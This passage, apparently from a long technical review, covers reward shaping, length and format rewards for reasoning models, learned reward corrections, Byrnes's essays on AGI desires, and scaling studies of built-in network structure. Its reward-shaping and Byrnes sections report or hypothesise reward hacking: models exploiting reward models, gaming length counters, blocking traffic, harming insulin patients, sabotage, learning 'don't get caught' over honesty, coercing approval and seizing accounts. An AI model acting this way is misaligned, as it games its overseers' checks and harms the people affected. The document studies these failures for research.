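Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't cause this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses for an agent that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

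[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later step. After n steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left. The second term is zero if the episode ends in a situation with zero potential, and it shrinks towards zero if the episode never ends. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

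Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The value of every action in state s also changes by the same amount, from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen points out that the theorem also applies to near-optimal policies. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best with the bonus is also 0.1 below the best without it.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is 0 at the goal, −1 one step away and −2 two steps away.

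| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| From one step away to the goal | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| From one step away to two steps away | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |
| From two steps away to one step away | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |

With the new bonus, finishing still earns 3. A round trip now earns −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, so pacing forever earns 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1. Without any bonus, finishing earns 2 and pacing earns 0. The new bonus adds 1 to both, so finishing still earns 2 more than pacing.

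Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. In this corridor, for example, a plain bonus of 0.5 is harmless only because of the goal's value and the discount factor.

### Conditions and limits

The potential must be zero wherever an episode can end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Suppose an agent can leave a room through exit A, worth 2, or exit B, worth 1. If B has a potential of 5 and A has a potential of 0, then with a discount factor of 0.9, leaving through B earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent learns to choose the worse exit.

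Sources differ on whether the potential Φ may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that it may, while *Length Value Model* (2026) states that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. The potentials cancel only if the program subtracts the same value on leaving a situation that it added on arriving. If it updates Φ in between and subtracts the new value, the difference stays in the total as an unintended reward.

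The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential is the true value of each situation, which in the corridor is 2 one step from the goal and 1.8 two steps away. With this potential, the best move always earns exactly 0 in total, and a step away from the goal immediately earns 0.9 × 1.8 − 2 = −0.38. An agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly, but a designer who knew all these values would hardly need a learning agent.

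A bad potential can slow learning. If the designer mistakenly uses the distance to the goal instead of its negative, the agent earns 0.8 for moving from one step away to two. An agent that hasn't found the goal yet will learn to walk away from it. Reaching the goal is still the best policy, but the agent may not discover this before training ends. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these bonuses has the same effect on certain learners as starting them with value estimates taken from the potential. The bonus therefore works like a first guess that the agent can correct with enough experience.

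*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based ones sped up learning only marginally. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune, because the designer could make them larger or smaller without disrupting training.

The theorem protects the original reward, whether or not that reward is what the designer wanted. It also doesn't help when the designer wants to add a second goal, as developers of language models often do.

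### The price of a short answer

Language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. The reward for mathematics can be a simple hand-written rule, because a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained on the sum of two rule-based rewards, one for accuracy and one for the format of the answer. Its developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because the language model tended to exploit the reward models' errors in large-scale training, which is known as reward hacking.

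Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so a common third rule penalises length. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests a simple version on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. The table shows its results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The last column applies the formula to the averages and omits a further term that kept the model close to its starting behaviour.

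| Training steps | Average length | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 tokens | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 tokens | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 tokens | 35.6% | 0.209 |

Training raised the reward by about 40% while accuracy fell by a third. With this penalty on length, 20 extra tokens of reasoning increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On a harder set of problems, the untrained model was right 15.3% of the time and used an average of 97.3 tokens, so its average reward was about −0.33, lower than if it had given up immediately.

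One remedy is to apply the length term only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a correct answer scores 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer scores 0, so the model gains nothing by giving up. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that rewarding brevity only in correct answers produced higher accuracy and shorter text than rewarding it in all answers. When wrong answers also received the length reward, a short wrong answer could score about as well as a long correct one. But *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward still often reduces performance.

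NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes earlier losses in accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to the penalty itself. Its method cuts off any answer that exceeds a length limit and improves several details of the training procedure. Output became more than 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than that of all previous baselines. Two other differences may also matter. A cut-off doesn't penalise tokens below the limit, so the model earns no extra reward by giving up accuracy to save a few more of them. NVIDIA also worked with models that wrote very long answers, whereas the small Llama model had only 78 tokens to begin with and probably little to spare.

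A potential-based bonus avoids the trade-off, but it doesn't favor shorter answers. *Length Value Model* trains a network to predict how much text remains, and suggests using the prediction as a potential. This could give the model feedback at every token without changing the task. A developer who wants shorter answers for their own sake has to change the task and decide how much accuracy to give up for each token saved.

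A length rule can also have unintended effects. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a penalty on the number of words led models to reason in Chinese. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so the word counter probably miscounted them. The same paper tested three kinds of length pressure on three models and found that they don't always make the written reasoning less useful to people who monitor it. The side effects therefore depend on the rule and the model, and a developer has to check for them.

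### Format rules

In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained ten models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. All ten improved. For example, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B across several tests rose from 10.6 to 22.0. When they also subtracted 1 for answers in the wrong format, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer answers without getting better, and Qwen-2.5-7B performed worse later in training. Zeng and colleagues explain that strict format rules discourage exploration, especially in models that are bad at following instructions. Such a model may reason well and still lose reward for how it presents the result.

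The format rule may also be unnecessary. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the model quickly learned the right format from a reward for correct answers alone. The checking program looked for the answer only between two markers, so a correct answer anywhere else earned nothing.

In *SSRL* (2025), by contrast, a format reward improved performance on every test, and answers grew much longer without it. This format divided the work into thinking, searching and gathering information, so it may have taught the model a useful way to proceed, which a rule about where to put the final answer does not. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing both kinds of format on the same models and tasks.

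Each extra reward term also gives the model something new to exploit, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The survey cites evidence that models which learn to exploit their rewards in training may go on to more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage.

### Learning a correction to the reward

If a hand-written reward is roughly right, a learner can correct it, much as a robot can learn corrections to a base controller. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, define the reward as

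reward = hand-written part + learned correction.

The correction is learned from comparisons in which a judge sees two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. The program uses the clips' total rewards to calculate the probability that the judge will prefer each, then adjusts the correction to make the judge's actual choices more probable. Suppose the hand-written part gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2. The predicted probability that the judge prefers B is then e² / (e² + e³), or about 27%. If the judge picks B and training makes the correction subtract 1 from A and add 1 to B, that probability rises to about 73%.

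Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, mostly with a program as the judge. On two tasks, opening a lock and pressing a button, agents trained only on the hand-written reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with the correction reached 100%. They also reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, because the correction learned that low scores went with good behaviour.

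The hand-written part also made the system less sensitive to bad judgments. When 10% of the judge's choices were wrong, agents that learned the whole reward from comparisons pressed the button in only 16% of trials, compared with 98.8% for agents that also had a hand-written part. When 15% were wrong, success fell to 2.3% and 46%, respectively. In a test on a real robot arm after 800,000 steps of simulated training, a reward based on the distance between hand and object raised success from 0% to 95% on the hardest task. On an easier pushing task, it raised success only from 90% to 95%.

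Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied rewards that lead to much worse behaviour. In one simulation, self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and learned to block the on-ramp so that slower vehicles couldn't join. In another, an insulin controller saved money in ways that harmed the patient's health. In a third, the agent had to water tomatoes, but visiting the sprinkler made all of them look watered.

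The method of Cao and colleagues performed poorly on these tasks, probably because an agent trained on a very bad reward produces mostly bad clips, and comparing them reveals little about good behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore compared the agent's behaviour with that of a second policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. They also designed the correction to stay near zero when the hand-written reward ranks two clips correctly. When it ranks them wrongly, the correction should lower the worse clip's score before raising the better clip's score. This suits rewards that overvalue something, as the pacing bonus does.

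In four test environments, with three runs each, this method matched or outperformed every alternative, even when the second policy acted at random. The preferences came from a program that knew the true goal, so the results don't show how well people would spot the faults. For example, a person who saw only that the tomatoes looked watered might approve of the agent at the sprinkler.

### A small built-in system that steers a large one

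Byrnes's proposal to write sympathy and approval into a future AI relies on the same division between hand-written and learned parts. He compares the brain's hard-coded circuits, which he calls the "Steering Subsystem", to the part of a company's software that lists specific rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return in California. The rest of the brain can learn almost anything, and the rewards determine what it learns. A squirrel's brain might reward burying nuts while a human brain rewards gaining status, just as the same learning program can master chess or Go depending on its reward.

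In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes distinguishes these built-in drives from explicit goals. Nobody is born with a drive to get out of debt, and the brainstem has no concept of debt. That goal develops from simpler drives and what a person has learned. Similarly, a programmer can't directly write in a goal such as honesty, because a fixed program can't easily recognise honesty.

Byrnes thinks an AI would need curiosity to become generally intelligent, but not compassion. He cites sociopaths who understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Developers could leave such instincts out and reward an AI for increasing a bank balance instead, and it might still be very capable.

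### Correcting desires too much or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two kinds of learning in an AI with a built-in reward. One improves its knowledge of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to fit the reward. The longer the second kind of learning continues, the more closely the AI's desires match the reward, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward includes human approval, a powerful AI could learn to force people to approve.

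One response is to stop adjusting the desires at some point and let only the knowledge grow, but the timing is difficult. If the pacing agent reaches the goal before it discovers the loop and then stops learning, it may keep the intended behaviour. But it earns the bonus on its first step forward and reaches the goal only at the end of the corridor, so it may well learn to pace first, and stopping then would preserve the mistake. Byrnes makes a similar argument about honesty. An AI that annoys people whenever they catch it misleading them will probably learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead", because their annoyance is more directly connected to catching it than to being misled.

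Stopping early has other drawbacks. The desires that remain may depend on the order in which the AI happened to learn things. They may also rest on vague concepts, such as human flourishing, that change as the AI learns more. A person can check a strange new case against feelings of sympathy or disgust, but an AI without such instincts would have to extend the old concept to cover the case, perhaps in a way people would find absurd.

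Byrnes thinks people partly avoid this dilemma because their brains adjust some desires only in certain situations. For example, people learn compassion when others are present and don't unlearn it when those others are out of sight. He offers no way to build this into a machine and considers both kinds of error serious.

### Are simple drives too weak to matter?

One critic argued to Byrnes that drives such as a reward for a bank balance are useless in complex environments. Rewarding the score barely works in some simple video games, and the real world doesn't display a score. On this view, a capable learner needs a general drive to explore and to gain influence over what happens next. Hunger and pain are less useful for learning because they stop mattering once the animal has eaten or the injury has healed. The critic attributes most human goals, including status, to the general drive and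 to culture.

Byrnes answers that developers will want an AI to do something in particular, not just to be capable, so they will add a reward for that to its curiosity. The critic agrees that they could but expects the result to be disastrous, because the AI's best strategy would be to take control of the account. So the objection is about whether a simple drive can make an AI capable. It gives no reason to think such a drive would be harmless in an AI that was capable for other reasons.

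The experiments with language models support part of each position. Training on about 8,000 problems with a very simple reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, raised the average score of Mistral-Small-24B from 27.6 to 49.6. The trained model also solved more problems than the original when both had many attempts at each, so training did more than make the model's usual answers more consistent. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of text. Zeng and colleagues also found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the model, as the critic would expect, because a model that never solves a problem never receives the reward. A simple reward can therefore be very effective for a model that already knows a lot, but it is a weak way to teach one that knows little.

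The evidence for Byrnes's worry about too much correction is mixed. The length penalty fits it well, since reward rose and accuracy fell between steps 30 and 50. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on their repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved for traffic and a simulated pandemic, but eventually got worse for insulin. The risk of training longer on an imperfect reward thus depends on the errors that remain. None of these agents tried to manipulate the people who trained it, so the results don't show whether the extreme cases Byrnes describes would occur.

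A reply to Byrnes's essay raises the possibility that people learn much of their morality from culture. For most of history, few people objected to slavery even when they saw slaves suffer every day, so inborn compassion can't explain why later generations did. The reply adds that current models such as Claude Opus can already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases using what they have learned from text and later training. This weakens the claim that an AI needs human instincts to extend a moral concept sensibly, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Byrnes is concerned with situations far outside anything in that text.

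Byrnes and his critic also disagree about whether curiosity needs direction. Byrnes fears that a curious AI with no built-in interest in people might spend for ever studying clouds or the patterns that a simple computer program generates. The critic replies that babies hear so much speech that any good learner would learn it. Language models did learn language without a built-in speech detector, but their developers had filled the training data with human writing, which directed the models' learning towards people before any reward was involved.

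## Do hand-designed parts stop mattering as models grow?

A language model trained on enough text doesn't need a built-in speech detector, and many researchers expect other hand-designed parts to become unnecessary too. As models, datasets and computing budgets grow, training may produce whatever a designer would have built in. Experiments at a range of sizes support this for some parts but not for others.

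### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases this expectation on the history of AI, especially game-playing programs. For decades, most chess programmers tried to build human knowledge of the game into their programs. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on a massive search through possible moves. Computer Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Go programmers had tried hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton writes that these efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. Learning through self-play also helped programs succeed at Go.

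He attributes this to the falling price of computation. If computers never got faster, researchers could improve a program only by adding knowledge. But computers do get faster, so methods that can use the extra computation, mainly search and learning, overtake those that can't.

"Irrelevant, or worse" combines two claims, and Sutton makes both. One is that a large enough learner does just as well without built-in knowledge. The other is that a system with built-in knowledge ends up behind one without it. Sutton says that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". He argues that it takes up researchers' time and tends to complicate methods in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

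An invented example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a plain learner's error is 1/C^0.2, where C is the amount of computation used in training. A built-in part that is always right cuts this error to 0.3/C^0.2. A part that is slightly wrong makes the error 0.3/C^0.2 + 0.1, and training can't remove the added 0.1. A real error of this kind occurred when a limit on a robot's learned correction prevented it from taking the best action.

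| Computation C | Plain learner | With a part that is always right | With a part that is slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The part that is always right never does harm, but its advantage over the plain learner shrinks from 0.70 to 0.03 and may eventually become too small to matter. The plain learner overtakes the slightly wrong part at C ≈ 17,000, and beyond that the part does harm. Both parts still help at C = 1,000, so a researcher who stopped there would have recommended both.

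Sutton's history isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the winning programs differed from the losing ones in many ways at once. His computer vision example also complicates the argument, because the neural networks that replaced hand-designed edge detectors kept convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image. Sutton mentions this, but then lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in. Convolution is a built-in symmetry, since it treats a shifted pattern like the original.

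### Turn the molecule and the forces turn with it

Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule. If someone turns the molecule by 90 degrees, the correct forces turn with it. They keep their strengths and point in new directions. A network is equivariant if its predictions always follow the molecule in this way, whatever its weights are:

prediction(turned molecule) = turned prediction(molecule).

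Ordinary networks don't have this property. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) illustrates this with a function that many networks use, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating the arrow by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), but the function then returns (0, 0) when it should return (−1, −1). An ordinary network therefore has to learn the same physics again in many orientations.

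A designer can avoid this by building the network only from operations that work the same way in every orientation. The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples. Both methods use the same human knowledge, the first in the network's structure and the second in its training data. Rotation is a good test of the bitter lesson because Sutton explicitly names symmetries and rotational symmetry holds exactly for molecules and colliding objects.

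### Two scaling studies

To find out whether a part still matters at larger scale, researchers train each design with many different budgets and fit a curve to the results. Test error often follows a simple law:

error = F / C^γ.

The exponent γ determines how quickly extra computation reduces the error. If γ is 0.3, ten times the computation halves the error. If two designs differ only in F, one stays ahead by a constant factor as computation grows, but that factor changes if their exponents differ.

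In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues simulated three to ten solid objects falling and colliding. They compared two networks, each of which was given the objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next. One was a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other was an equivariant transformer with as similar a structure as possible.

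One series of experiments varied the amount of training data at a fixed computing budget. With few examples, the equivariant network, which has symmetry built in, did far better than the ordinary one. But the ordinary network became just as data-efficient when it trained on rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the examples over thousands of passes through the data.

In the other series, both networks had practically unlimited data, and the computation ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Augmentation makes no difference here, because the network sees each example only once. The equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one at every amount of computation. The exponents were 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the ordinary one, too close to tell whether the difference is real. If it is, the ordinary network would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations,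 100 million times the largest amount in the study.

Halving the error is a large gain, since the ordinary network would need about 13 times the computation to do the same. But computation here means the number of operations, and Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant network made poorer use of the hardware, so much of its advantage could disappear when measured in hours.

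The study's ordinary network also contained a good deal of built-in knowledge. It ignored the order in which it received the parts of a scene, and it moved each object as one rigid body. In early tests, enforcing rigidity improved predictions substantially. The study therefore compares a network with several built-in parts to one with an extra part.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of building in symmetry widens as models grow. They trained four kinds of network to predict molecular energies and forces, using up to 34 million examples.

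| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent γ | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 40% |

In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fitted curves, eSEN's advantage over the unconstrained network grows with computation. At 10¹⁵ operations, the curves give an error of 0.93 for the unconstrained network and 0.70 for eSEN, a ratio of 1.3. With a thousand times the computation, the errors are 0.35 and 0.043, a ratio of 8. To halve its error, the unconstrained network needs about 130 times the computation, while eSEN needs less than six times. Because equivariant networks often run inefficiently, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on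 identical hardware. The designs with more built-in geometry still improved faster.

### Why one gap stayed constant and the other grew

Much of the growing advantage seems to come from how much geometry a network can express, because symmetry alone can't explain the differences in this table. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The exponent also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let eSEN represent finer directional detail, although both versions satisfied the symmetry exactly.

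The exponent for EGNN, the simplest of the symmetric designs, is only 0.03 higher than for the unconstrained network. Brehmer and colleagues found a similarly small difference between their two networks, but in the opposite direction. The two studies may therefore conflict less than their main conclusions suggest.

The two studies also compared equivariant networks with different baselines. Brehmer and colleagues used a transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found transformers unstable on their task, so they used networks in which neighbouring atoms exchange information. Their unconstrained version got worse as they added layers, while the equivariant ones kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers, so a better unconstrained design might narrow the gap. Each study covers only one task, and each of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's models had to fit on a single processor with 40 GB of memory.

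The ordinary network did not overtake the equivariant one in either study. For an exact symmetry, this is evidence against the claim that built-in knowledge becomes a hindrance, at least up to the budgets tested.

### The same symmetry as a training penalty

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also taught the unconstrained network the symmetry through its training objective. For each molecule, the program made five randomly rotated copies and added a penalty when the predictions for them differed from the correctly rotated answers.

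The exponent relating error to computation stayed at about 0.14. Error fell slightly faster with more data but more slowly with more weights, and the paper suggests that these effects cancel out. Each example also took six times as much computation to process. At an exponent of 0.142, this leaves the error about 29% higher than ordinary training would with the same amount of computation.

Other ways of teaching the symmetry had similar limits. Averaging the network's predictions over several rotated copies of the input at test time lowered the error by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off. In another experiment, which trained the networks for 100 passes through 1% of the data, augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting and restored its usual exponent, but eSEN's lead still grew with computation.

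The same knowledge thus had a different effect depending on whether the designers built it into the network's structure or added it as a penalty. When the symmetry is part of the structure, every possible setting of the weights obeys it, and training only has to choose among those settings. With a penalty, the network starts among settings that mostly break the symmetry and has to use data and weights to learn it approximately. Banerjee and colleagues describe the same difference between hard and soft physical constraints. However, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried only one simple penalty, and they note that another kind might scale differently.

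### Photographs, where data can replace the symmetry

The results for images are closer to what Sutton would predict. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built quarter-turns into a modern image classifier and compared the modified version with the original on nine datasets of about 3,300 to 262,000 pictures. They chose quarter-turns because a square grid of pixels can be rotated this way without blurring.

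When both networks trained from scratch, the equivariant one had a sixth of the weights but was more accurate in all 27 paired runs, by 10.26 percentage points on average. Its advantage shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in data. The fitted line puts the advantage at about 14 points with 10,000 pictures and at zero with about 267,000. When both networks first trained on ImageNet-1K, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, the ordinary one was more accurate by 2.84 points.

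This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the symmetry from the effect of network size. The built-in symmetry may have become a hindrance, but the ordinary network's extra weights may also have helped it learn from the larger collection.

Hölzl and colleagues found no tendency for the symmetry to help more on pictures with no natural way up, though one might expect it. The gain was largest, at 27.87 points, for photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always upright. It was only 1.85 points for microscope images of tissue, which have no upright direction. The tissue dataset was also the largest of the nine, which fits their conclusion that built-in symmetry makes up for scarce data.

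Augmentation worked well for the colliding objects but lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 7.71 points. A likely reason is that physics is the same in every direction, while most photographs are upright. Rotating them at random makes the network learn views that don't appear in the test. Brehmer and colleagues also trained for thousands of passes through the data, which gave augmentation time to work.

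Orientation is also useful information. Hölzl and colleagues passed the symmetric network's results to the final classification step in two ways, one that kept track of orientation and one that discarded it. Keeping it was better by 4.97 points on average. On photographs of scenes, the version that kept orientation scored 38.5%, the ordinary network 35.8%, and the version that discarded orientation 27.7%. A built-in part that organises information is therefore safer than one that discards some of it, because later layers can still learn to use what the designer thought was irrelevant.

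### The cost of a special design

A design that needs fewer arithmetic operations can still be slow. AI chips work fastest when multiplying large tables of numbers, but equivariant networks often use many small, specialised operations. Hölzl and colleagues' network needed 37% fewer operations than the original network but at first classified pictures at less than half the speed. After the researchers reorganised the calculations, the two networks ran about equally fast.

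Lippmann and Hamprecht add that these networks can be hard to train. Researchers know less about good starting weights and settings for them, and the time people spend tuning and debugging may cost more than the computation. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its developers found that they didn't need built-in rotational symmetry and left it out "to simplify the machine learning architecture". Their choice is an example of Sutton's argument about complicated methods, since the symmetry was correct but they preferred a simpler network that could learn what it needed.

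Some designers keep the ordinary network but first rotate every input to a standard orientation. The program predicts the forces in that orientation, then rotates them back to the original one. This guarantees the symmetry without special layers, but it can fail on nearly symmetrical objects. For example, if a tiny dent determines how an almost perfect ball is rotated, replacing that dent with one elsewhere hardly changes the ball's shape but can completely change its standard orientation.

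Experiments with a local version of this method, which gives each atom its own standard position, complicate the usual advice to build in symmetry when data is scarce. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that networks using the local version improved faster as data increased, but that data augmentation could be more accurate on small datasets. They consider the evidence conflicting and advise against any general rule.

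### Does one design suit every task?

Large models usually have to do many things, so a part that helps with one task may hinder another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*. A transformer passes its signals through a few fixed mathematical curves, and designers normally use the same curves for every task. Teney and colleagues let training adjust the curves for one task, froze them, and then trained new networks from scratch with the frozen curves. Like the evolved instincts in Hallawa and colleagues' agents, these curves were found by a search but stayed fixed while the new networks learned.

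The experiments used eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, copying a sequence and checking whether brackets match. The tuned curves often helped a lot. Networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster, and results varied much less between runs. But when a network used curves tuned for a different task, most of the benefit disappeared, and many networks did worse than a standard transformer. The curves transferred mainly between similar tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed.

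On English text and computer code, the tuned curves brought small gains and worked about equally well across datasets. On a collection of children's stories, they changed the share of words or word parts predicted correctly by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on the size of the network. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good compromise for language but a poor fit for algorithms.

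This is another reason general designs tend to do better as models take on more tasks. The tuned curves suited their own tasks but were too narrow. Teney and colleagues used networks that are tiny by current standards, and they accept that the differences may vanish with more data. They haven't yet tuned curves for several tasks at once, which might produce a design that handles both language and arithmetic well. The standard transformer also has hand-designed parts, including the signals that mark word order, which some researchers remove late in training.

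### A lookup table inside a language model

Engram, a recent memory module for language models, runs against the trend towards fewer hand-designed parts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the module, which was developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek with Peking University. Ordinary transformers have no way to look anything up. One model in an earlier study needed about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", gradually combining the words to represent first a country, then a title and then a person.

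Engram looks up such phrases directly:

1. It takes the last two and the last three tokens and ignores differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula turns each group into row numbers in a very large table.
3. The model fetches those rows, which contain numbers that it learned in training.
4. A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the result to add to the model's own signal.

The gate is necessary because the lookup ignores the wider context. The same words can mean different things, and unrelated phrases can share a row. If the fetched content doesn't fit the context, the gate moves towards zero. In examples that Cheng and colleagues examined, it opened at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

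The Engram experiment compared two models that each had 26.7 billion weights, used the same amount of computation per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The comparison model was a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The Engram model replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with a lookup table that had the same number of weights.

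| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The Engram model scored higher than the other model on every benchmark in the comparison, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After further training on long texts, it scored 97.0 at finding several hidden items in a long document, against 84.2 for the other model. It improved more in reasoning than in trivia, although a lookup table should mainly help with facts. Cheng and colleagues explain this by saying that the table reduces the routine work done in the early layers. The signals in the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model, so more layers remained for harder processing.

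How well the table works depends on its position, its gate and its size. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single table worked best at layer 2. At layer 1, the model hasn't yet gathered enough context to set the gate well, and at deeper layers it has already done much of the work that the table could have saved. Removing the gate was among the most damaging changes tested. At both computing budgets tested, the model performed best when the table got about 20–25% of the weights that are idle at any moment and the experts got the rest. If the table takes too much, the model loses the capacity to reason about context.

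A model trained with Engram also comes to depend on its table. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in the finished model, its score on trivia questions fell to about 15, which was 29% of its original score. The model that never had a table scored 48.8. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, the model with its table switched off kept 81–93% of its score. Switching off the table also disturbs the rest of the network, so some of the loss may not come from missing knowledge.

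DeepSeek has since used the idea at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 552 billion weights in its main network and 196 billion in Engram tables, about 26% of the total. The model has many other changes, so its results don't show how much the tables contribute. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that a Qwen model also uses this kind of layer, and that DeepSeek dropped a small processing step after the gate, which Cheng and colleagues had already found to make little difference.

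Engram is a hand-designed part that still helps at a scale of billions of weights, but it contains no hand-written knowledge of language. Its designers added a lookup for short phrases, and the model learned during training what to store there and when to use it. Sutton asks for built-in methods that can find and capture the world's complexity, and Engram is arguably one.

### From the structure of a network to its behaviour

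These results carry over only partly to reflexes, filters and bonuses. A rotation rule for molecules is true in every case, so it removes only wrong answers from the learner's options. Engram learns its content in training and has a gate that can shut that content out. A reflex such as "turn away from the nearest obstacle" is right in most situations but wrong in some, so it is more like the slightly wrong part in the invented example. As the learner improves, the reflex causes a larger share of the remaining error.

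The hand-written knowledge in chess and Go programs was also built-in behaviour, since it concerned how to play well. Sutton's history is therefore better evidence about built-in behaviour than about symmetries, though he applies the lesson to both.

In the scaling studies, every network trained on data from the same source, whatever its structure, but a robot's reflex also determines which situations the robot reaches and so what it can learn from. Extra computation may not help if the reflex keeps the robot away from situations it needs to learn from. With a faulty bonus, such as the one that rewarded pacing, a larger model can even do worse.

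Some built-in behaviours need not become a hindrance. A learner can still take the best permitted action when it corrects a base controller whose mistakes it can fully cancel, or when a perfect safety filter checks its actions. Similarly, a model with an exact symmetry built in can still make the correct prediction.

None of these scaling studies varied a reflex, so this answer is an inference from their results and from the smaller robot experiments. A direct test would repeat Montes-Gonzalez's comparison with larger networks and much longer evolution. If the bitter lesson holds for reflexes, robots with evolved priorities should gradually learn to ignore the reflexes and catch up with robots controlled by the network alone, while robots with hand-set priorities should stay behind.

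## When should a built-in part be withdrawn?

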